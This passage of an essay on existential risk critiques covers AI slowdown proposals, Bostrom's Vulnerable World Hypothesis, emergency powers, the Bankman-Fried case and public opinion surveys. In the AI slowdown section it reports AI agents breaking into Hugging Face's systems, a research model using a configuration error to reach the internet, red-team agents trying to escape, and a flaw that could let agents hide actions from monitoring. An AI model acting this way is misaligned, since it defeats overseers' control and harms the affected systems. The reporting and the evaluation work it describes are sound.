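Lists like this one suffer from selection bias, because whoever draws them up chooses the cases. Suppose people try to hold back 100 technologies, and they abandon 72 of the 80 that offer little gain but only four of the 20 that offer a large gain. The overall success rate is 76 per cent, but the rate for technologies that offer a large gain is only 20 per cent. A critic looking for examples of restraint will find most of them among technologies that offer little gain.

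There is also a bias in the other direction. The atomic bomb is well known, but a project that a few scientists quietly decided not to start leaves little for historians to find. Apparent successes can also turn out to be failures. Somebody who drew up the list in 1980 might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, but the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme began to emerge only after one of its scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Similarly, the absence of a known human clone doesn't prove that none exists.

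Six cases are too few to show how often restraint works, but they suggest that cheating is a bigger danger when the gain is large and nobody can check for it. They also suggest that a large gain doesn't make the spread of a technology inevitable.

### Attempts to slow AI

AI is much harder to restrict than cloning, because it offers companies enormous profits and governments a possible military advantage. Yet proposals to restrict it have become much more common among people who fear a catastrophe. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists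 broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people signed. Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among them, but at first no leader of an AI company was.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The signatories said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but were not yet asking for one.

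The US government had already shown that it could hold back particular products. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted who could use finished models but didn't stop the companies from training new ones.

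OpenAI also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for concern. In July, its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. There was also early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. But OpenAI released Astra in early September, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described major gains in coding, science and cybersecurity. It also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

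OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used the time to have teams of agents try to escape, and then repaired the weaknesses they found. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. The pause was long enough to fix known faults, but OpenAI alone decided when it began and ended.

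### Amodei's plan and the governments' replies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September for slowing down the whole industry (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

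He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and find ways to verify them.

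Amodei says this doesn't mean halting training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argues that today's models are much more informative, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about when to use a pause, but a company can use it every year to put one off, since next year's models will be more informative still.

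Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the plan and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed it and thought companies could hold back what they had developed, even though research itself was unlikely to slow.

Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but doesn't think Amodei should decide how fast AI develops. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technology follows money and regulation changes where the money is. He also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might therefore protect its lead. That is a reason for somebody else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the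 danger.

The two governments whose agreement mattered most were hostile. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method. Companies could follow the accord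 and still train new models as fast as they liked.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for legislation based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

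### Does the charge of determinism still hold?

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that people worried about existential risk seldom asked how to stop dangerous technologies. That is no longer a fair description of many of them. Hinton and Bengio have called for a prohibition, and over a thousand people who build the systems have signed a call for the option of slowing down. These calls show that people can fear extinction from AI and still think its development can be delayed. The signatories may not belong to the academic field that Cremer and Kemp were criticising, so it is unclear how far its scholars have changed their minds.

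Amodei, too, is only partly a determinist. He believes that nobody can stop AI altogether, but he writes that its risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Structural critics have made the same point about endogenous hazards.

Cremer and Kemp also asked whether determinism in the field was a belief about what is possible or a wish to have the technology. Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" combines the two. To separate them, Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his objection is about feasibility, and evidence on monitoring and treaties could change his mind. If he wouldn't, most of the disagreement is about whether the benefits are worth the risk. Mowshowitz suspects Amodei would still oppose a full pause.

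The belief that nobody can stop a technology can also help make itself true. The sociologist Taylor Dotson, who studies how citizens come to regard technologies as unavoidable, notes that scholars have long considered technological determinism antidemocratic (Dotson 2015). Companies that assume their rivals will build a system anyway have a reason to build it first, and voters who assume the same see little point in objecting. But saying that a slowdown is possible won't be enough to change this if companies would still gain by cheating.

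### What would make a slowdown hold

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. This could mean two different things. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 units if both slow down, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone.

Let p be the probability that the other company slows down. Slowing down is worth 3p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing down is better whenever p is more than one half. Both companies would like to slow down, and they mainly need enough information to trust each other, which outside evaluators could provide.

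Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4 units, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. The companies are then in the same position as the two that skipped their safety tests, and trust will not help. A penalty of more than 1 unit for racing would help, because slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the other company did.

The employees' letter and the executives' statements fit the first case, but the money at stake fits the second. Karpf mentions that Anthropic had been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, which would strongly tempt any company that thought its rivals had slowed down. The companies may be sincere now and still give in later, so voluntary promises are a weak basis for a long slowdown.

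Even the information is incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, AI companies have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed that a company whose model failed a safety test should pause and notify its rivals, who would then pause related work too. OpenAI's interruptions resemble the first part of that scheme, but nothing obliged its rivals to pause their own work.

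A government can impose the penalty on companies in its own territory. The suspensions in the summer of 2026 suggest that the United States could do this within weeks if it wanted to. No comparable authority exists over the United States and China. Rival nuclear powers agreed to limit their missiles during the Cold War, but they could count each other's silos by satellite. Satellites can also find the large data centres used to train the most powerful AI systems, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. The incident hotline that the White House arranged with China in September might help each government learn about the other's accidents, but it wouldn't show how fast the other was developing AI.

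## Does the framing encourage dangerous policies?

Making certain that nobody is secretly training a dangerous AI system or growing a dangerous virus would require watching a great many people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies so destructive that governments might need to watch everybody. Critics see the paper as a warning about existential risk research itself, because almost any measure can seem justified if the whole future is at stake.

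### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physics might have allowed anyone to build one from glass, metal and a battery. Even if governments had then closed physics departments and confiscated glass, somebody would still have worked out how to build one.

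Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade.

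He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Strong global governance |
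| 2b | Very many people gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than ours | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A hidden danger turns a reasonable-looking project into a disaster | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

Surveillance matters most for the first type. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction if they could and can't be deterred. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a few of them could be enough to cause such destruction.

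Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI systems. If the software detects something suspicious, an official watches the recording and can send the police or a drone. The tags blur intimate body parts, and other people and machines monitor the officials. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The cheerful names are presumably ironic, but he takes the system seriously as a way to stop a type 1 disaster.

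### How conditional is the argument?

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says that surveillance could help a despot crush a rebellion or an intolerant majority silence everyone else, and that a captured world government might end political progress permanently. The paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against these measures. His defenders can fairly say that he is analysing a hypothetical and names the dangers of these measures.

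Cremer and Kemp answer that Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted its ideas in a TED talk, a podcast and a magazine article. They think an aspiring autocrat could easily use the paper. But they overstate his position when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". He advises starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

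But one of Bostrom's arguments applies before we know whether the hypothesis is true. A worldwide monitoring system would take years to build, and we might have only days to respond to a dangerous discovery. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it largely unused. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests a design in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can see the data. This would help against a rogue official, but much less against a government that could replace all the parties.

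Belief in an astronomically valuable future doesn't clearly favour the Panopticon. Suppose the system would eliminate a 5 per cent chance of a recoverable disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity, but would carry a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who counts only present people might accept it, because it would save 60 million lives in expectation. A longtermist should be much more reluctant, because the disaster would barely reduce the value of the long future, whereas the tyranny would put all of it at risk. If the disaster were extinction, a longtermist would have a strong reason to accept the system. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold below extinction, so his case for surveillance doesn't depend on trillions of future people.

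The techno-utopian definition of existential risk does affect which alternatives Bostrom considers. He rules out stopping technological development altogether, partly because that would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap, in which we must either build technologies that require universal surveillance or fail by refusing to build them. Bostrom does support abandoning particular dangerous lines of research, which offers a way out of the trap, but someone who doesn't regard a technological plateau as a catastrophe has many more options.

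Cremer and Kemp also doubt that the surveillance would work. They say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the states and companies that control surveillance often create the hazards themselves. Bostrom partly agrees with the second point. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make type 2a dangers worse, since modern states have used their control over citizens to raise armies and fight larger wars.

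### Pre-emptive force and the size of the future

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom imagined that someone could build tiny self-replicating machines capable of destroying the biosphere, and that a country refused international controls. He wrote that other countries might then have a responsibility to attack it first, even without general agreement, but should use no more force than necessary. He also wrote that going ahead with the technology "must be interpreted as an act of aggression". Cremer and Kemp quote this sentence but omit Bostrom's qualification that he meant going ahead without sufficient regulation.

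Many people who have never thought about the distant future would accept a strike on a machine that was about to kill everyone. The prospect of many future lives affects the decision more when the danger is uncertain. If a strike would certainly kill a million people, how much must it reduce the risk of extinction to save more lives than it takes?

- If we count the eight billion people alive today, it must cut the risk by more than one in 8,000.
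- If we count 10¹⁶ future people, it need only cut the risk by more than one in ten billion.

Counting future lives lowers the reduction in existential risk needed to justify violence by a factor of more than a million. No intelligence agency can distinguish a reduction of one in ten billion from no reduction, or from an increase. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A rule that permits violence on the basis of tiny probabilities makes such mistakes much easier to justify.

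The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, warned more generally in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that viewing current problems through the lens of existential risk can shrink them to almost nothing while "justifying almost anything" that improves our odds of spreading beyond Earth. He credited the point to Torres. In the version carried by Common Dreams (2021), he recalls that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis used the thousand-year Reich in the same way. Singer doesn't suggest that anyone now writing about existential risk would condone atrocities. Cremer and Kemp make the same comparison with Marx and, like Singer, think the danger lies in what other people could do with the ideas.

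The comparison with Stalin shows that people can use the promise of a magnificent future to excuse terrible acts, but not how often they do. Tyrants have also excused such acts by appealing to God, national honour and public order. Longtermists also differ from Stalin in that their theory gives them a strong reason to fear permanent dictatorship.

### Securitisation and the bomb

Describing an issue as a threat can also change who makes decisions about it. If someone with authority calls it a threat to survival and enough people agree, it can move from ordinary politics into national security, where secrecy and exceptional powers are easier to justify. Political scientists call this "securitisation". Cremer and Kemp think talk of human extinction is especially open to this use, since no larger threat is possible. Their claim that the field is already inclined towards security is weaker. They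 cite phrases such as Ord's "existential security", but wanting security doesn't imply wanting the army to provide it.

Cremer and Kemp's main historical example is the atomic bomb. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. They report Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and tens of millions of people would be dead within half an hour. They cite Elaine Scarry, who calls this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that it violates the constitution. They also cite the historian Alex Wellerstein on nuclear secrecy, which they say did little to stop the bomb from spreading but weakened democratic control of the armed forces.

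Harry Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself in August 1945, after the second bomb, partly to keep it from the generals. Later, missiles that could arrive in half an hour left little time for anyone else to take part. But Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that, for a significant part of the Cold War, presidents had delegated the authority several ranks down. Sole authority for an elected president may be safer than such delegation, though it still gives one person a great deal of power.

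Secrecy presents a dilemma because some information is dangerous. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* published Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits protected the people who made the weapons. Bostrom quotes him while discussing how hard it would be to keep a dangerous discovery secret.

Nuclear secrecy began during the war with Germany and Japan and continued through the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Few of the officials who created it were thinking about the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Governments may therefore respond to a frightening technology with secrecy whether or not anyone describes the danger as existential.

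### Do emergency powers save lives?

Cremer and Kemp call the urge to seize emergency powers in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". They report that more people died in natural disasters when the executive used more emergency provisions. But the study behind this claim, Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (2024), examined the powers that constitutions make available, whether or not governments used them.

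The data cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations. Each is a year in which a natural disaster affected at least one person in a thousand in that country. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored constitutions on how easily leaders could declare an emergency and on what leaders gained by doing so, such as powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then estimated an equation of this form:

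ln(deaths) = α + β × ln(people affected) + γ × (emergency powers) + other factors.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A positive γ means that, for disasters affecting the same number of people, more die where the constitution gives leaders more powers. The other factors included income, population, land area, trade, government spending, the form of government, region, year and deaths in the previous year.

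Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where constitutions gave leaders greater emergency powers, and that the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. How easily leaders could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths in the main results. Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected the extra powers to help with rescue, and suspect that governments use them for other purposes.

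They interpret the link as causal, partly because disasters are largely matters of chance and countries with more disasters don't have more permissive constitutions. But the constitutions themselves weren't random. Countries with weak public services or a history of strongmen may write more powers into them and also handle floods badly, and controls for income and form of government may not capture this. The result also didn't depend on whether a government declared an emergency. If misuse of emergency powers caused the deaths, we'd expect a clearer difference between disasters with and without a declaration. The study gives us a reason to doubt that such powers save lives, but it can't show that using them kills people, and an earthquake is a poor guide to a pandemic that threatens everyone.

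There is more direct evidence that governments abuse emergency powers. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their own constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. During the pandemic, however, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk, as Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution*. Elections are therefore only a partial check on governments when a danger is new and frightening.

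### "Super intelligence" as national security

In 2026, national security officials took on a larger role in US policy on what the government calls "super intelligence". The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models that summer are part of this trend, since governments use such controls mainly to keep sensitive technology from rivals.

Existential risk arguments probably contributed to the change in policy. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the word "superintelligence" familiar, and executives had publicly warned of catastrophe. But these arguments fit the policy badly. Trump wanted to win the race, which wouldn't reassure anyone who thought the winner's system might kill everyone. Rivalry with China explains the export controls and the refusal to slow down. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face better explain the new interest in auditors and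 in an incident hotline with China. These two causes seem to explain most of the change, though we don't know what officials said in private.

People who warn about a technology can lose control of what follows. In 1939, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one. Their warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Szilard later argued for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area instead of a city, and the government ignored him. Researchers who persuade a government that AI could be decisive may likewise make it want to build AI faster.

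### The Bankman-Fried case

Sam Bankman-Fried's career looks like a test of whether expected value reasoning encourages individuals to do wrong. According to New Humanist, he was a physics student interested in animal welfare when MacAskill met him in 2012 and persuaded him to earn a lot of money and give it away. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his fortune peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud after hearing that his trading firm, Alameda Research, had spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. In March 2024, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

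Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, pleaded guilty and testified against Sam Bankman-Fried. She said he thought that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit his utilitarianism, and that he would toss a coin if tails destroyed the world and heads made it more than twice as good. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a similar bet, with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, and he was willing to take it repeatedly.

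Each round of that bet multiplies expected value by 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Most people would stop early, partly because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. A donor trying to solve enormous problems has less reason to stop, because the second billion may do nearly as much good as the first. Bankman-Fried's philosophy therefore gave him a reason to take risks that someone who wanted the money only for himself would avoid.

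Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction doesn't show that his utilitarianism caused the fraud. The jury had to decide whether he intended to defraud people, not why. He also spent money on expensive property, celebrity advertising and politics, and after FTX collapsed he agreed with a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Bernard Madoff ran a much longer fraud with no utilitarian motive, and many effective altruists have taken well-paid jobs to give money away without stealing any.

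New Humanist says the case highlighted the pitfalls of expected value. That is fair if it means such reasoning can weaken a person's resistance to risk and rule-breaking. But a careful calculation would have included the customers' losses, the chance of discovery and the damage to every cause he supported, and would probably have shown that he shouldn't do it. He was doing the calculation himself, though, and badly wanted a particular answer.

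### Are the safeguards part of the theory?

Defenders of longtermism have long warned against this kind of reasoning. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future*, published a few months before FTX failed, that naive calculations that favour doing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice. Ord advises readers in *The Precipice* not to take irreversible actions unilaterally and not to abandon their integrity because the stakes are high. Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument about duty to choices that break no serious moral constraint.

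Total utilitarianism contains no moral constraints against acts such as fraud, so anyone who accepts both the theory and such constraints has added the constraints. A utilitarian can still defend a firm rule against fraud by pointing to human error. Suppose people who think a fraud would do good are right one time in ten, and that a successful fraud produces 100 units of good while a failed one does 50 units of harm. The expected value of acting on their judgement is (0.1 × 100) − (0.9 × 50), or minus 35 units, so they should follow the rule. But if success would produce a million units of good and failure would still do only 50 units of harm, by the same reasoning they should break it. Failure might also do far more harm when the stakes are high, for example by discrediting everyone who works on the problem. The calculation can then favour the rule again, but only if the person tempted to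 break it includes that harm.

The warning against acting alone is better grounded in the theory. Suppose ten laboratories can each publish a dangerous result. All want what is best for humanity, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse". Someone who cares only about consequences therefore has good reason to consult the others before acting, and perhaps to accept their decision.

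The same reasoning counts against letting a country decide alone to launch a pre-emptive strike, which Bostrom was willing to allow in 2002. But it offers no protection when everyone makes the same mistake. It also didn't lead him to rule out unilateral power in his later paper, where he writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower able to impose a solution in a sufficiently dire emergency would "theoretically be satisfactory".

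Taking moral uncertainty into account gives little protection against dangerous policies if we multiply each theory's stakes by our confidence in it, since total utilitarianism then tends to win. We could instead imagine a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to our confidence in it. If we give total utilitarianism a 1 per cent chance of being right, it gets one seat in a hundred and can't authorise a massacre by itself. This arrangement is sensible, but we can't derive it from total utilitarianism, which implies that we should follow it alone.

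People can sincerely adopt all of these safeguards and still abandon them when they think they have found an exception, so it helps if someone else can overrule them. FTX had very little such oversight. The executive who took over after its collapse reported that many of its companies had never held a board meeting.

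## What the public thinks, and whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The public's views matter if outsiders are to check the people who work on existential risk. Cremer and Kemp suspected that the techno-utopian view was a fringe position, and they thought experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's moral intuitions. Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of both claims.

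### Philosophers and transhumanists

Cremer and Kemp cited a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. About 26 per cent favoured deontology, which puts duties first, and 18 per cent favoured virtue ethics, so none of these theories had a majority. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers let philosophers choose more than one theory, and about 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, though only 21 per cent chose it alone. Total utilitarians must be a smaller group, but neither survey counted them.

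Cremer and Kemp also cited the 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists, 90 per cent of them men, but it didn't measure how many other people share transhumanist views. The Pew Research Center came closer to measuring this in a survey of about 10,000 American adults, published in 2022. In that survey, 56 per cent thought widespread use of computer chips in the brain to process information much faster would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Philosophers were more divided on a related question in 2020, when about 45 per cent said they would choose immortality and 41 per cent said they wouldn't. Transhumanism looks like a minority view among the public, though someone could dislike brain chips and still hope that people will be very different in a thousand years.

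### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Parfit expected most people to think that the step from peace to a war that kills nearly everyone is worse than the further step to extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first or the second difference was greater. Those who chose the second found extinction "uniquely bad".

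Other participants read one of four changed versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder that survivors could go on to a long future, and the fourth described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

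| Version | British adults (1,251) | American adults (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit predicted that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert and colleagues found that he was right about most people, but that people who work on existential risk usually judge the second difference to be greater. The gap between these people and the public is less than half as wide when both groups imagine the same wonderful future. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term unless somebody mentions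 it.

The last version, however, changes several things at once. It guarantees that the survivors recover and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. It also describes happier human beings, not posthumans or digital minds, so people can agree that losing such a future would be terrible without accepting the techno-utopian approach. A longtermist can fairly say that many people share her view of extinction once they think about the future, but a critic can reply that they first had to be told the future would be utopian.

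### Bad, but not the top priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how much people want done about extinction. About 69 per cent of 185 Americans and 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants said extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. Most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese participants.

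Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, and 63 per cent agreed. It's easy to agree with that when there are no other issues to weigh it against. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

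These answers are hard to reconcile. A 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, not counting anyone unborn. Yet the median American said the chance would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction became the top priority. Coleman and colleagues gave people a 10-to-15-minute course on multiplying probabilities by stakes. The course did not change how they ranked extinction against other problems, and those who took it gave lower estimates of the risk than those who hadn't (a median of 5 per cent instead of 12).

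People may not believe the percentages they give. The median American also wanted the world to spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk, which would be more than $10 trillion a year, and few are likely to have considered what they would give up to pay for it. The ranking is probably a better guide to what voters would support, and it suggests that they want governments to do something about extinction but don't share the strong longtermist's priorities.

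### Happy people and distant generations

The public seems to share one premise of total utilitarianism. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and then add one person. On a scale where 4 meant the world would be as good as before, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. On average, the 157 participants rejected Narveson's view that creating happy people is neutral.

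They weren't total utilitarians, though. In a second experiment, with 369 people, adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, but adding one to a world of ten billion scored only 4.74. On the total view, the two additions are equally valuable. If the value people see in an extra life has fallen by more than half at ten billion, we can't assume they would see much value in the 10¹⁶th life.

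Participants also gave suffering extra weight. Even when they accepted that the happiness and the suffering were equally intense, they said on average that about 62 per cent of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world at all. In other experiments they cared about average as well as total welfare, and some thought that adding people who suffered slightly less than everyone else would improve a miserable world. When asked to reflect, they moved closer to judging worlds by total welfare alone. Reinstein, summarising two independent evaluations, called the work a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what the public thinks.

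Concern for future people is common, but it seems to end long before the dates that matter to longtermists. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked 499 Americans to place the present generation and the next 50 inside or outside their circle of moral concern, counting 25 years to a generation. On average, concern reached zero at the 28th generation, about 675 years from now. Participants thought governments should consider about 16 generations when making laws. A second group of 499 guessed that other Americans would say 13.

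Answers varied widely around the average. The standard deviation for moral concern was 21 generations on a scale that ended at 50, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. Some presumably cared about every generation on the list, and might have said they cared about people a million years from now if the researchers had asked. Law and colleagues cite earlier work in which about a fifth of Americans showed very high concern that didn't decline with distance. According to Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025), people with this impartial outlook tend to be more altruistic and utilitarian.

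In four experiments with 4,698 people, described in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno (2024) found that participants felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now. Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. In the European surveys covered in *Responsibility to future generations*, the share of people who endorsed such a responsibility ranged from 25 to 79 per cent. Interviewers in one survey noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while those in another offered a checklist.

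### Slowing down AI

Americans are much more united about AI. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent chose developing AI quickly even with fewer rules. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 adults in which 64 per cent said superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Five per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

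The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, and few people will say they want a dangerous technology before anyone has shown it to be safe. Gallup's question covered data security as well as safety, so someone worried only about her medical records would have chosen the rules. Neither poll asked what people would give up for a slowdown. But the margins are so wide that better wording would probably not reverse the results. On this question, most of the public sides with the people most afraid of extinction against the AI companies that want to go faster.

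### What unpopularity can show

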